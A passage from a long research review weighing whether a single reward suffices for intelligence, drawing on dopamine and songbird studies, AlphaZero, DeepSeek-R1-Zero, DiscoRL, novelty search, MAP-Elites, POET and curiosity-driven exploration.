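The dopamine signals for water and nutrients are more separate after the animal has swallowed. In *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*, Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022) let thirsty mice drink for five minutes and kept recording their dopamine neurons afterward. About ten minutes after the mice started drinking, as water reached the blood, 39% of the neurons became active in a second wave. Salty water, which dehydrates, produced no such wave. Nutrients delivered to the stomach also activated dopamine neurons, but how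 strongly a neuron responded to nutrients did not predict how it responded to water.

Grove and colleagues also tested whether the delayed dopamine signal matters for learning. Each lick of one flavoured drink triggered an infusion of water into the stomach, and each lick of another triggered saline. Mice came to prefer the first flavour, unless the researchers silenced their dopamine neurons after taking the drink away. The experiment shows that this learning needs the delayed signal, but because the silencing wasn't limited to neurons that respond to water, it doesn't show whether the learning needs separate signals for food and water.

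### A teaching signal without value

Some dopamine signals don't seem to measure reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, trained mice to go left or right depending on whether a burst of tones was mostly high or low. In the lower front part of the striatum, dopamine followed reward prediction error. In the tail of the striatum, it followed what they call action prediction error, the difference between the action a mouse takes and how strongly the sound predicted it. If a mouse goes left, the error is 0.8 when its past choices gave that action a probability of 20%, and 0.05 when they gave it 95%.

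The dopamine signal in the tail of the striatum shrank as the mice learned the task, and grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise. It did not change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than expected. When the researchers artificially triggered dopamine there, the mice became more likely to repeat the same choice after the same sound.

In Greenstreet and colleagues' model, action prediction errors help consolidate choices that reward has already favoured. They can't teach a mouse which choice earns a reward, because they would reinforce a bad habit as readily as a good one. This is strong evidence against the idea that all dopamine neurons broadcast one number, but weaker evidence against the reward-is-enough hypothesis, since Silver and colleagues allow an agent extra learning signals that help it collect reward.

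### Why a songbird might need two signals

In *Reward Is Not Enough*, an essay with the same title as Glukhov's, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021) gives a reason why one signal might fail. Suppose a bird's brain can score each attempt at a song from 0 to 10. The bird also has to divide its time between practising and foraging, and a bad singer needs the most practice. If the reward for each attempt is its score, and a poor attempt earns 2 while foraging earns 5, the worst singers will stop practising. If each attempt instead earns 10 minus its score, bad singers will practise, but the reward will also train them to sing badly.

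Byrnes considers rewarding a bird for improving, but a slow learner would then get almost no reward for practising, even though it should persist. Rewarding the desire to sing well would require genes that could identify an abstract thought that most birds probably can't have. He proposes sending different reward signals to different brain circuits. The circuit that controls the voice gets more reward for better sounds, and the circuit that chooses activities gets more reward for practising when the song is poor.

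One objection is that a reinforcement learner maximises its return, so it could accept 200 poor attempts for the sake of thousands of good ones later. But a young bird hasn't experienced those later rewards, so it would have to practise at a loss before discovering them.

A more complicated formula can also do both jobs, at least for a bird that does not plan far ahead. Each attempt could earn 10 minus the bird's recent average score, plus the amount by which the attempt beats that average. If the average is 2, an attempt that scores 3 earns 8 + 1 = 9 and one that scores 1 earns 8 − 1 = 7, so the bird practises and improves. If the average is 9, a typical attempt earns 1 and the bird goes foraging. But a bird that planned far enough ahead would keep singing badly to keep earning about 8 points per attempt. Byrnes's argument therefore shows that a single signal is awkward for doing both jobs,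 but not that it is impossible.

Byrnes writes that evolution found the two-signal solution. He refers to his earlier post *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, which he has since marked as having "important errors". Experiments on zebra finches provide better evidence.

In *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds*, Murdoch, Chen and Goldberg (2018) used a flashing light and a short burst of noise. In some tests, the light or noise came on when a bird landed on a particular perch, and in others when the bird sang a chosen syllable at too low a pitch.

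| Stimulus | When landing triggered it | When low pitch triggered it |
|---|---|---|
| Flashing light | Birds avoided the perch | No detectable change in pitch |
| Noise | Birds preferred the perch | Birds raised their pitch by about 9 Hz a day |

The same noise therefore attracted birds to a perch and discouraged them from singing a syllable a certain way. Murdoch and colleagues found that the birds preferred the noisy perch even while singing. This is evidence against the explanation that a single reward made noise good in general but bad during singing. Each test used only five or six birds, but the effects were large.

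In *Dopaminergic error signals retune to social feedback during courtship*, Roeser, Gadagkar and colleagues (2023) measured dopamine in thirsty male finches. They recorded from Area X, a part of the striatum specialised for song, and from a nearby area outside the song system. When a bird was alone and silent, a light that signalled water raised dopamine in both areas. To make a bird hear itself sing badly, the researchers played a distorting sound over one of its syllables. Dopamine then signalled an error in all 19 recordings from Area X, but in only 2 of 9 from the other area.

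When a female was present, the song-error signal in Area X fell by about half, the response to the water light weakened during singing, and dopamine in Area X rose when she called during the male's song. Water signals reach both areas while song-error signals go mainly to one, so the brain seems to combine both designs. The bird's priorities also change how strongly dopamine responds to each event. These experiments support Byrnes's claim that different circuits receive different signals, but they didn't test whether singing badly makes practice more rewarding.

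Within the song circuit, learning looks much like ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement* (2025), Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues recorded six young males as they learned to sing. Dopamine in Area X rose after a syllable that was closer to its eventual adult form than the previous 11 attempts, and fell after one that was further away. Over the next few hundred attempts, the song tended to shift toward versions that had been followed by more dopamine.

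Young finches memorise an adult male's song and then practise copying it, so their standard for a good song is learned, whereas in Byrnes's example it is hard-wired. In *Correctness is its own reward*, Gong, Duarte and colleagues (2025) propose that a brain circuit learns to cancel out the adult's song, so that any activity left over while the young bird sings represents an error. In a simulation, this error signal was enough to train a simple agent to copy a song. A learner may therefore have to build one of its own rewards before using it.

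### Wishful thinking

Byrnes also argues that reward would corrupt perception if it trained the whole brain. He imagines a man, Ned, whose brain responds to any bad event by changing all its connections to make that event less likely. While camping in the outback, Ned hears scuttling, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. His brain might learn to avoid such trips, which would be useful. But it might also learn to keep his eyes shut when something scuttles, or to stop recognising spiders, because these changes would also make such a fright less likely.

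A defender of reward could point out that people who can't see spiders get bitten. In the long run, this makes accurate vision more rewarding only if bites take away more reward than fear does. Suppose Ned loses 1 point to fear whenever he sees a spider, but seeing it lets him avoid a bite, which would lose him 100. If one unseen spider in 50 bites, he loses an average of 2 points for each spider he fails to see, so accurate vision is better. If only one in 200 bites, he loses an average of 0.5, and not seeing spiders earns him more reward. Even in the first case, Ned might miss dozens of spiders before he was bitten and could learn from it.

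Byrnes thinks brains avoid this problem by training perception on other signals. Early visual and auditory processing seems to learn by predicting its own input. The brainstem and hypothalamus, which calculate rewards, seem to learn little or nothing. Dopamine may also help animals learn facts that have no immediate value. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (Costa, Shimbo and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine in rats tracked errors in predicting neutral cues as well as rewards.

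Silver and colleagues can accept much of this, because their agent may also learn from its own predictions. Byrnes expects they would call such a system a more sophisticated form of reinforcement learning, but says the paper gave him a different impression. The spider example is a good argument against training every part of a brain on reward alone, but it doesn't show that the agent needs a second goal, since accurate perception can help it get reward.

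### The reply from evolution

Defenders of a single reward can also reply that these drives evolved through selection for one quantity, reproductive fitness. Vamplew and colleagues accept this but distinguish evolution from the animals it produces, which pursue several objectives. Byrnes complains that "Reward is enough" blurs the same distinction. In his view, the hypothesis is trivially true if reward means fitness, and mostly false of animals if it means a single signal that trains the brain during life.

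Selection on one criterion, fitness, has produced intelligence, but an animal can't use fitness as a learning signal. A finch never finds out how many descendants it will have, and it can't learn from a fatal mistake. It needs earlier signals, such as thirst or the sound of a wrong note. In *Can reinforcement learning model learning across development?*, Sandbrink, Christian and colleagues (2024) use separate systems to simulate learning across lifetimes and learning within each one.

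The reply from evolution therefore places the single objective outside the animal's lifetime. An engineer could run 1,000 kitchen robots for a year, copy the design of the one with the cleanest kitchen, and repeat the process. The engineer would be selecting on one number, but each robot would still need one or more signals to learn from during the year.

How strong the reply is for artificial agents depends on whether their training is more like evolution or a single lifetime. Training that resembles evolution might use one reward and still produce an agent that develops several learning signals of its own. If training is more like a lifetime, which is what Byrnes expects for advanced AI, the designers have to decide which signals the agent receives.

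### From brains to machines

Even if brains rely on several signals, artificial learners might not need to. Murdoch and colleagues suggest that separate song circuits help a bird work out which action caused an outcome. A bird links a sound to its singing only if the two are less than about a tenth of a second apart, whereas a food reward can reinforce several seconds of earlier behaviour. If the same dopamine signal reached every circuit, a good note could also reinforce whatever wing movements the bird was making. Artificial networks can use backpropagation, which calculates how each connection influenced the chosen actions, but this alone doesn't identify which actions led to the reward.

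Evolution also modifies existing brains, so an animal may have several signals partly because its ancestors did. All the finches in these experiments had several signals, so no comparison group had to learn everything from one. Researchers can make that comparison with artificial agents by training the same learner once with a single signal and once with several.

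## Systems trained on a single reward

No one has yet fully tested the reward-is-enough hypothesis, but several artificial systems come close enough to be informative. They differ in whether they have a single goal, a single feedback signal or a single internal signal.

### AlphaZero

Silver and colleagues give AlphaZero as a small-scale example. It receives a reward of 0 until the game ends, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had studied openings, shapes, tactics and endgames in Go separately, each with its own objective. AlphaZero learned all of these together, and also learned to balance influence against territory, which no one had satisfactorily formalised. In chess, AlphaZero used the same method to learn different abilities, such as keeping its pieces mobile.

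*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of AlphaZero, which learned without any human games. In 1,000 games against the leading chess program Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

AlphaZero can learn from such a sparse reward partly because it plays against itself. A beginner facing Stockfish would lose every game, and a constant reward of −1 would give it no way to tell better play from worse. In self-play the opponent is always about equally strong, so AlphaZero continues to see both wins and losses.

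AlphaZero's network produces an estimate v of the final result and a probability p(a) for each move a. Before moving, the program searches ahead and arrives at improved probabilities π(a). Once the game has ended with result z, training reduces

(z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large weights in the network. Suppose the network estimated 0.2 in a game it went on to win, and gave a move a probability of 10% where the search gave it 60%. The first term is 0.8² = 0.64, and reducing it raises the estimate. Reducing the second term moves the 10% towards 60%. AlphaZero therefore has a single goal and a single reward but two internal signals, and the search supplies a target for every legal move while the result is only one number.

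An agent can evidently play a game far better than people and still lack an ability that its training rarely rewarded. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, an open-source Go program similar to AlphaZero. The opponent won more than 97% of games, largely by getting KataGo to leave a large ring-shaped group of stones open to capture, and human players learned to use the same tactic.

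### Predictions alongside the game score

Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, trained the same kind of agent with and without extra learning signals. Silver was one of the authors. Their agent, UNREAL, explored 3D mazes and earned points for things like finding apples or reaching a goal. It also practised three auxiliary tasks:

- **Pixel control.** A grid divides the image into small cells. For each cell, the agent learns how it would act if it wanted to change those pixels as much as possible.
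- **Reward prediction.** From a few recent frames, the agent predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero.
- **Value replay.** The agent gets extra practice at estimating its return from stored experience.

The pixel-control policies never choose the agent's actions, but they help the policy that does because they share most of its network. Both can therefore use what the network learns about walls and movement.

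Across 13 maze levels, the auxiliary tasks raised the average score from 54% to 87% of an expert human's. On average, UNREAL needed about a tenth as many steps to match the best performance of the agent without those tasks. These large gains were in learning speed and in performance within a fixed amount of training, so they don't show that the simpler agent could never have caught up.

The game score was UNREAL's only goal and external reward, but internally it also learned to maximise a separate quantity for every cell of the grid. Silver and colleagues allow for this because the extra signals serve the score. The result still suggests that "one reward is enough" can be misleading as advice on how to build a learner, even when it is true of the goal.

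A more recent agent, Dreamer, depends even more on prediction. It learns a model of its world by compressing and reconstructing what it sees, then practises in imagined runs. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (2025) presents it as a general algorithm that doesn't need reconfiguring for each new domain. In one experiment, the researchers blocked either the reconstruction error or the reward-related errors from shaping the agent's internal representation. Blocking the reconstruction error hurt performance more. This fits Byrnes's argument that perception should learn from something other than reward, although reward still determined what Dreamer tried to do.

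### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In 2025, reinforcement learning on checkable answers became a prominent way to improve reasoning in language models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an unusually simple case. To create DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base on questions in areas such as mathematics and coding, without first showing it worked examples of the desired reasoning.

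The reward had two parts, which DeepSeek added with equal weight. For accuracy, a program compared the final answer to a maths problem with the correct one, or ran submitted code on test cases. The format part rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required places. Nothing in the reward measured the quality of the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network as the judge because it expected the model to find ways to exploit one.

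The training method was group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which scores each output against others for the same prompt. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and each answer's advantage, which sets the size and direction of the update, was

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

If all 16 answers have the right format and 4 are correct, the accuracy rewards have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes every part of a correct answer more likely, including any faulty steps.

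On AIME 2024, a US mathematics contest for school students, the model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers became much longer, and it increasingly checked its work, revisited earlier steps and tried other approaches. Its answers also mixed Chinese and English and were often hard to read, and the reward did not penalize either problem.

The starting accuracy of 15.6% matters as much as the final 77.9%. If the model has a 15.6% chance of solving a question, a group of 16 answers has a 93% chance of including at least one correct answer. If the chance were one in a million, only about one group in 62,500 would include one. In the other groups, the accuracy reward would be 0 for every answer, so the model would learn nothing from it. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of words), many of them from human writing, made the model accurate enough for this reward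 to be useful.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already reflected on its own answers sometimes before any reinforcement learning. They also showed that GRPO's formula can favour longer answers among those that are wrong, so answers getting longer during training isn't in itself a sign of better reasoning.

Researchers disagree about how much such training adds. Yue, Chen and colleagues, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), gave models many attempts at each question, which can reveal solutions that a model rarely finds. A model with a 2% chance of success per attempt has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. Trained models did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved more questions. This suggests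 the reward mostly made existing solutions more frequent. But *ProRL* (2025), from researchers at Nvidia, found that models trained for longer solved some problems that the original model failed on every attempt.

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, unrelated to whether its answers were correct. Its score on a standard set of maths problems rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards did little for some other model families. At least for Qwen, much of the improvement must have come from bringing out what the model had already learned in pretraining.

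DeepSeek-R1-Zero received one number per answer, which combined two criteria. It had fewer internal signals than UNREAL because its training algorithm, GRPO, doesn't need a separate estimate of the return. Its results are good evidence that a simple reward can greatly strengthen abilities a model already has in rudimentary form, but weak evidence that such a reward could produce them from nothing.

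### A learning algorithm discovered by maximising return

People wrote the learning rules for all the systems described so far. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes DiscoRL, an approach in which a computer finds the rule. Silver and Singh, who helped propose the 2021 hypothesis, also worked on DiscoRL.

In DiscoRL, a second neural network, the meta-network, replaces the equations that normally tell an agent how to learn. It takes in the agent's predictions and rewards and determines how the agent should change. At first it is random, so the agents learn nothing useful. Many agents then use the same meta-network, each in its own environment, and the researchers calculate how a small change to it would affect the agents' performance. Writing η for the meta-network's weights and Jₑ for the return in environment e, the process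 searches for

the η that maximises the average of Jₑ(agent trained with η)

The agents also make predictions to which the researchers assign no meaning, and the meta-network learns how to use them. An earlier system, described in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), learned its own alternative to value estimates. It trained only on toy problems, but the resulting learning rule also worked on Atari games.

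The first version of DiscoRL, Disco57, learned from 57 Atari games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1, its average over the middle half of the results was 13.86, higher than any earlier rule's, including that of MuZero, AlphaZero's successor. It also did well on ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, without having trained on it. The second version, Disco103, also trained on ProcGen and a set of 3D tasks. Oh and colleagues tested both versions on three other games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, and found that performance improved with the number and variety of training environments.

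Some of the unnamed predictions anticipated large rewards and how random the agent's future choices would be. DiscoRL therefore supports the possibility, raised by Vamplew and colleagues, that a learner given one overall objective might develop its own internal signals. The process resembles evolution more than learning within a single lifetime, because the meta-network improves based on the performance of many agents.

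However, DiscoRL has a single standard only at the top level, and that standard is an average of returns from dozens of games, each with its own reward. Its variety also came from adding environments, so it doesn't test what one reward can produce in one complex environment.

### Why today's strongest models don't settle the question

The strongest language models of 2026 have many of the abilities on Silver and colleagues' list, including knowledge, language and generalisation. Their developers first train them to predict human text and then apply many rewards, such as correct answers, human preferences and rubric scores. If such a model can plan or persuade, the ability might come from the text, from one of the rewards or from a combination, so the model can't confirm that a single reward would have been enough.

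The success of systems trained on human text and many rewards can't refute the hypothesis either, because showing that one route works doesn't show that another fails. Developers' choice of that route also doesn't show that a single reward isn't enough, because human text is a shortcut they have good reason to take even if the slower route would also work.

Pretraining a language model also optimises a single number, the probability that the model gives to the next token, so its success is evidence for the power of one simple objective. It is not evidence for learning by trial and error, because the model's predictions during pretraining do not affect the text it receives next. Silver and colleagues accepted in 2021 that this objective had brought progress on many language problems. They doubted that it would be enough for language that has consequences, as when a salesperson learns which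 words lead to a sale, or for unforeseen events that no collection of text could cover.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would train an agent on one simple reward in one rich environment, with no human data. The hypothesis does not require all these conditions, but an agent that started with human text might get its abilities from the text rather than from the reward, and the result would be as ambiguous as it is for today's models.

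| System | Reward | Environment | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Win or loss | One board game at a time | None |
| UNREAL | Game score | One game or maze level at a time | None |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Correct answer and format | Questions with checkable answers | Pretraining text |
| Disco57 | The scores of 57 games | 57 Atari games | None |

AlphaZero meets two of the three conditions, but a board game is far from a rich environment. The missing experiment would combine AlphaZero's simple reward with a world where many abilities are useful, including communication with other agents.

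The experimenters would need to fix the reward and the list of abilities in advance. They would also need to repeat the experiment with an unrelated reward and see whether similar abilities appeared, because Silver and colleagues expect the choice of reward to matter little. To find out whether several rewards work better, they could train another agent in the same world with the same amount of computing, and give it the reward as a list.

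If an ability failed to appear, the experimenters could build it in by hand to find out whether the environment or the learner was responsible. Suppose the trained agent earns 60 points a day and never communicates. If adding a hand-written communication system raises the score to 80, the environment rewarded language and the agent failed to discover it. If the score stays at 60, that is some evidence that the environment gave the agent little reason to communicate, in which case the hypothesis does not predict that it would.

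### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Two of the researchers who wrote "Reward is enough" now lead companies attempting something close to this. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to use neither pre-training nor imitation. Huang and Lin, who invested in the company, write that its "superlearner" is meant to start with basic motor skills. They hope it will rediscover language, science and mathematics and then go beyond what people have achieved.

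Ineffable has the staff and money for a serious attempt. Kahn reports that it was valued at $5 billion in April 2026 and that Junhyuk Oh, who worked on DiscoRL, will run its reinforcement learning. Wojciech Czarnecki, one of UNREAL's designers, has also joined. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports that the company will use Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. No results from Ineffable appear to be public yet.

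Even if the superlearner works, how well it supports the hypothesis will depend on how it is trained. If the company builds thousands of tasks, each with its own reward, the designers' choice of tasks could supply much of what a single rich environment is supposed to supply.

Sutton and Khurram Javed, who founded Oak Lab in July 2026, object to relying on worlds that people build. In Sequoia Capital's interview, Javed argues that human engineers have to notice where a simulator is wrong and correct it, which limits learning to problems that people already understand. He would have the agent learn its own simulator from experience, so that it can fix the errors itself. Sutton accepts that an agent need not start from scratch, and he expects people to copy a robot that has already learned and let the copy continue from there.

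Sutton's plan for such an agent is the Oak architecture. In it, according to the abstract of his talk *The Oak Architecture*, every component keeps learning. A talk announcement from MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, lists five steps that the agent repeats:

1. It creates a new feature, which is a way of describing its situation.
2. It sets itself the subproblem of achieving that feature.
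3. It learns to solve the subproblem.
4. It learns a model of what happens when it uses the solution.
5. It plans with that model.

A kitchen robot might start to represent "the sink is empty", learn how to empty the sink and how long that takes, and then include this in its plans. Oak would therefore be another system with one overall reward and many internal goals, and its agent could create thousands of those goals itself.

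Oak Lab eventually wants to run a trillion-parameter agent on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses, and have it learn and plan as events unfold. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton's Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital, and Amplify* (2026) reports that Javed announced the funding in November but did not disclose the amount. Sequoia has therefore backed both companies.

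The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026) describes an early result published by Oak Lab about stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. This method spreads the correction for each error across all the network's weights, so the network learns noise along with real patterns. Sutton's older algorithm IDBD instead gives each weight its own step size, which determines how much the weight changes after an error. The step size grows when successive corrections go in the same direction and shrinks when they cancel out.

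Suppose a robot predicts dirty plates from the time of day and the flicker of a lamp. Corrections to the weight for time of day tend to point the same way until that weight is right, while corrections to the weight for the lamp point in random directions, so the robot learns to ignore the lamp. In Sutton and Javed's tests, a neural network version called NetworkIDBD learned the real pattern where irrelevant inputs overwhelmed the standard method. Better learning from a noisy stream of experience would help an agent with several rewards just as much as an agent with one.

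## Experiments that reward novelty and curiosity

AlphaZero and DeepSeek-R1-Zero could learn from a simple reward because some of their early attempts earned it. Learning is harder when a reward is sparse, meaning that almost nothing the agent tries earns it, or deceptive, meaning that scoring better now leads away from the goal. Designers often add another criterion, such as novelty or surprise, to the task reward, or replace the task reward with it.

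### Deceptive objectives and novelty search

Suppose a robot has to reach the top left corner of a maze. One corridor runs straight towards the corner but ends at a wall just short of it, and the real route first leads away to the right. If robots are scored by how close to the goal they finish, those in the dead end score best, and any small change to their behaviour makes the score worse. A search that keeps the best scorers will therefore fill up with robots stuck in the dead end.

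Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call such an objective deceptive. They propose novelty search, which ignores the goal and selects for new behaviour. It works on a population of neural networks, each controlling one robot:

1. Run each robot and describe its behaviour in numbers. In the maze, these are the coordinates of the place where it ends up.
2. Measure how far this behaviour is from those of the current population and of an archive of earlier robots that were novel in their time.
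3. Average the distances to the k nearest neighbours to get the robot's novelty score, ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ dist(x, μᵢ), where x is the robot's behaviour and μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbour.
4. Add the robot to the archive if its score is above a threshold.
5. Make altered copies of the highest-scoring robots and repeat.

Suppose the goal is at (1, 10), k is 2, and earlier robots ended in the dead end at (1, 9), (2, 9) and (2, 8). A new robot stops at (1, 8), only 2 units from the goal. Its squared distance to each of its two nearest neighbours is 1, so its novelty, the mean of the two, is also 1. Another robot stops at (8, 2), more than 10 units from the goal. Its squared distances to its two nearest neighbours are 72 and 85, so its novelty is 78.5 and novelty search selects it.

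Lehman and Stanley compared novelty search with two alternatives, using the same learning algorithm and settings for each:

| Robots selected for | Easier maze solved | Harder maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Nothing (random selection) | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

In the harder maze, selecting for closeness to the goal worked no better than selecting at random. Even in the easier maze, it needed about three times as many trials as novelty search.

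These mazes suit novelty search because their outer walls limit where a robot can end up. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the walls from the harder maze, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs, and selection for closeness to the goal solved it in 2 of 100. With the walls gone, a robot could do something new just by moving further into the empty space outside. The description of behaviour also includes information about the task. The goal is a place, so a search that spreads robots over all reachable places will eventually find it.

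Deceptive mazes remain a standard test, and *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) uses them. Besides rewarding novelty, another way to deal with deception is to keep the original objective but split it. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) does this, for example, by adding up the reward separately in each quarter of the maze, which gives four scores instead of one. A robot that does well in an unusual quarter can then count as a success even if its total is low. Lehman and Stanley note that splitting an objective can make a problem easier or harder.

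### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search rewards new behaviours whether they are good or bad. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) presents MAP-Elites, an algorithm that combines novelty with performance. The designer picks a measure of performance, such as a robot's speed, and some features of interest, such as its height and weight. The features divide the possible designs into cells, for instance one for tall, light robots and another for short, heavy ones.

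The algorithm starts with random designs and puts each in its cell. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, makes an altered copy of the design there, and measures the copy's features and performance. The copy goes in the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or the design already there performs worse.

This differs from searching for Pareto-optimal designs, because a feature doesn't have to be something anyone wants to maximize or minimize. A short, heavy robot keeps its place even if a tall, light one is faster, as long as no other short, heavy robot is faster.

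In one experiment, Mouret and Clune evolved small neural networks that had to report whether certain patterns appeared on both sides of an eight-pixel image. MAP-Elites sorted the networks into cells by how modular they were and how much wiring they used. Over 20 runs, it filled more cells, and filled them with better networks, than random sampling, a version of novelty search with local competition, or an ordinary search for performance alone. It even found better networks overall than the search for performance alone. Mouret and Clune call their data preliminary.

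Keeping inferior designs probably helped because some of them led to better ones. When Mouret and Clune traced the ancestors of some of the best networks, they found that these often came from distant parts of the map. They also cite a later experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for individual cells than separate searches aimed at each cell. The drawback is that the algorithm has to test many candidates, as Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) acknowledge in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*.

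### Evolving the problems too

A fixed maze allows only a limited number of new behaviours, so *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) changes the problems along with the solutions. It generates obstacle courses with gaps, stumps and rough ground, and trains a simulated two-legged walker for each course.

POET makes new courses by altering existing ones and keeps those that seem hard for the current walkers but learnable with more training. An earlier algorithm kept a new maze only if some current robot could already solve it, which slowed the move to harder problems. POET also tests walkers on each other's courses from time to time, and transfers a walker to another course if it does better there than the walker already training on that course.

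POET's walkers learned to cross courses that walkers trained on them from scratch could not cross. Walkers trained on a curriculum that built up gradually to the same courses also failed. Wang and colleagues found that transferring walkers between courses was essential, which suggests that useful practice for one course often came from another that nobody would have thought to include in its curriculum.

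Each walker trains on a single score for its own course. The variety comes from having many courses, so POET fits Silver and colleagues' emphasis on rich environments about as well as it fits the case for several criteria. POET also isn't fully open-ended, because its designers decide which kinds of obstacle can appear. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, acknowledges that the original still had difficulty balancing creativity with optimisation.

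### Curiosity bonuses

In reinforcement learning, designers usually add curiosity to the task reward:

total reward = task reward + β × bonus

where β sets how much the bonus counts. A prediction-error bonus pays the agent for being surprised. One version is

bonus = −log P̂(s′ | s, a)

where P̂ is the probability the agent gave to the next state s′ after taking action a in state s. If a kitchen robot is 90% sure that a drawer contains cutlery, finding cutlery earns a bonus of about 0.1. Finding something to which it gave a 1% chance earns 4.6. As the robot's predictions improve, familiar drawers pay less and unfamiliar ones become more attractive.

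The Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* is a common test of exploration bonuses, because a player has to do many things right before scoring any points, and dying sends the player back to the start. Screens rarely repeat exactly, so some methods use a pseudo-count, an estimate of how often the agent has seen something similar, and give a larger bonus when the estimate is low. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) surveys the field and concludes that pseudo-count methods do well on this game. Wang and colleagues describe how Go-Explore greatly improved on earlier results. It keeps an archive of the situations it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there.

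A prediction-error bonus can fail when there is unpredictable noise. If a screen shows one of four colours at random, the best possible prediction gives each a 25% probability, so the robot gets a bonus of about 1.4 for every colour, however long it watches. The same survey finds that pseudo-count methods are also sensitive to noise, because nothing stops the agent from returning to it.

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove that this can happen even to an agent that maximises its bonus perfectly. They imagine a machine with a display and an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns off the display. Play mode doesn't reveal this, but keeps the display responding to button presses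 with partly random output, according to a rule the agent already knows.

An agent that maximises surprise always chooses play mode, whatever its discount rate, because the display provides an average of 1 bit of surprise per response forever, even though the agent can learn nothing from it. An agent given a count-based bonus also chooses play mode over any period of at least 64 steps. An agent rewarded for information gain, which is how much its beliefs about the world improve, instead chooses inspection at every discount rate.

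Small differences between bonus formulas can change which behavior earns more reward. In another example from Viteri and colleagues, an agent can learn four unknown bits at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Suppose its bonus is the total change in the probabilities it gives to the 16 possible worlds. Learning all four bits at once raises one probability from 1/16 to 1 and lowers the other fifteen from 1/16 to 0, a total change of 1.875. Learning a single bit removes a probability of 1/2 from one set of worlds and adds it to another, a total change of 1, so the agent earns 3 for learning three bits one at a time, more than for learning all four at once. A bonus based on information gain avoids this because it gives 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second.

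### Six intrinsic rewards compared

*Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025) tested six intrinsic rewards in simulated worlds of 100 locations. Some worlds had a room where actions had random results, and some had a "sink", a room that many paths led into. The agents explored without any task reward, and the study measured how many locations they discovered, how accurately they learned the effects of actions, and how evenly they visited the locations.

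Across 135 types of world, agents seeking information gain did best on discovery and accuracy, and agents seeking novelty visited locations most evenly. The ranking depended heavily on the layout. Novelty was among the best rewards for discovery when the locations formed a line with many paths back to a sink, but among the worst when they branched like a tree, because agents heading for unfamiliar places left many actions untried.

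Agents seeking surprise spent much of their time in the random room, as the alarm example would suggest. Other agents sought empowerment, which means having many actions with different, predictable results. They explored badly because places they didn't yet understand seemed to offer little control.

Gruaz and colleagues then rewarded agents for novelty and information gain together. An equal mix came close to the best result on every measure and in every type of world. Mixed agents were also good at finding a hidden task reward. These results are fairly direct evidence that two criteria can guide exploration better than one, although the agents received them as a weighted sum. However, the worlds were small, and the agents had perfect memory and planned efficiently, so the same mix might not work as well for a neural network learning from images. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) also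 found that information gain led to more thorough exploration than novelty, both in small worlds and in tests with the Dreamer agent.

### Diversity from uncertainty about the reward

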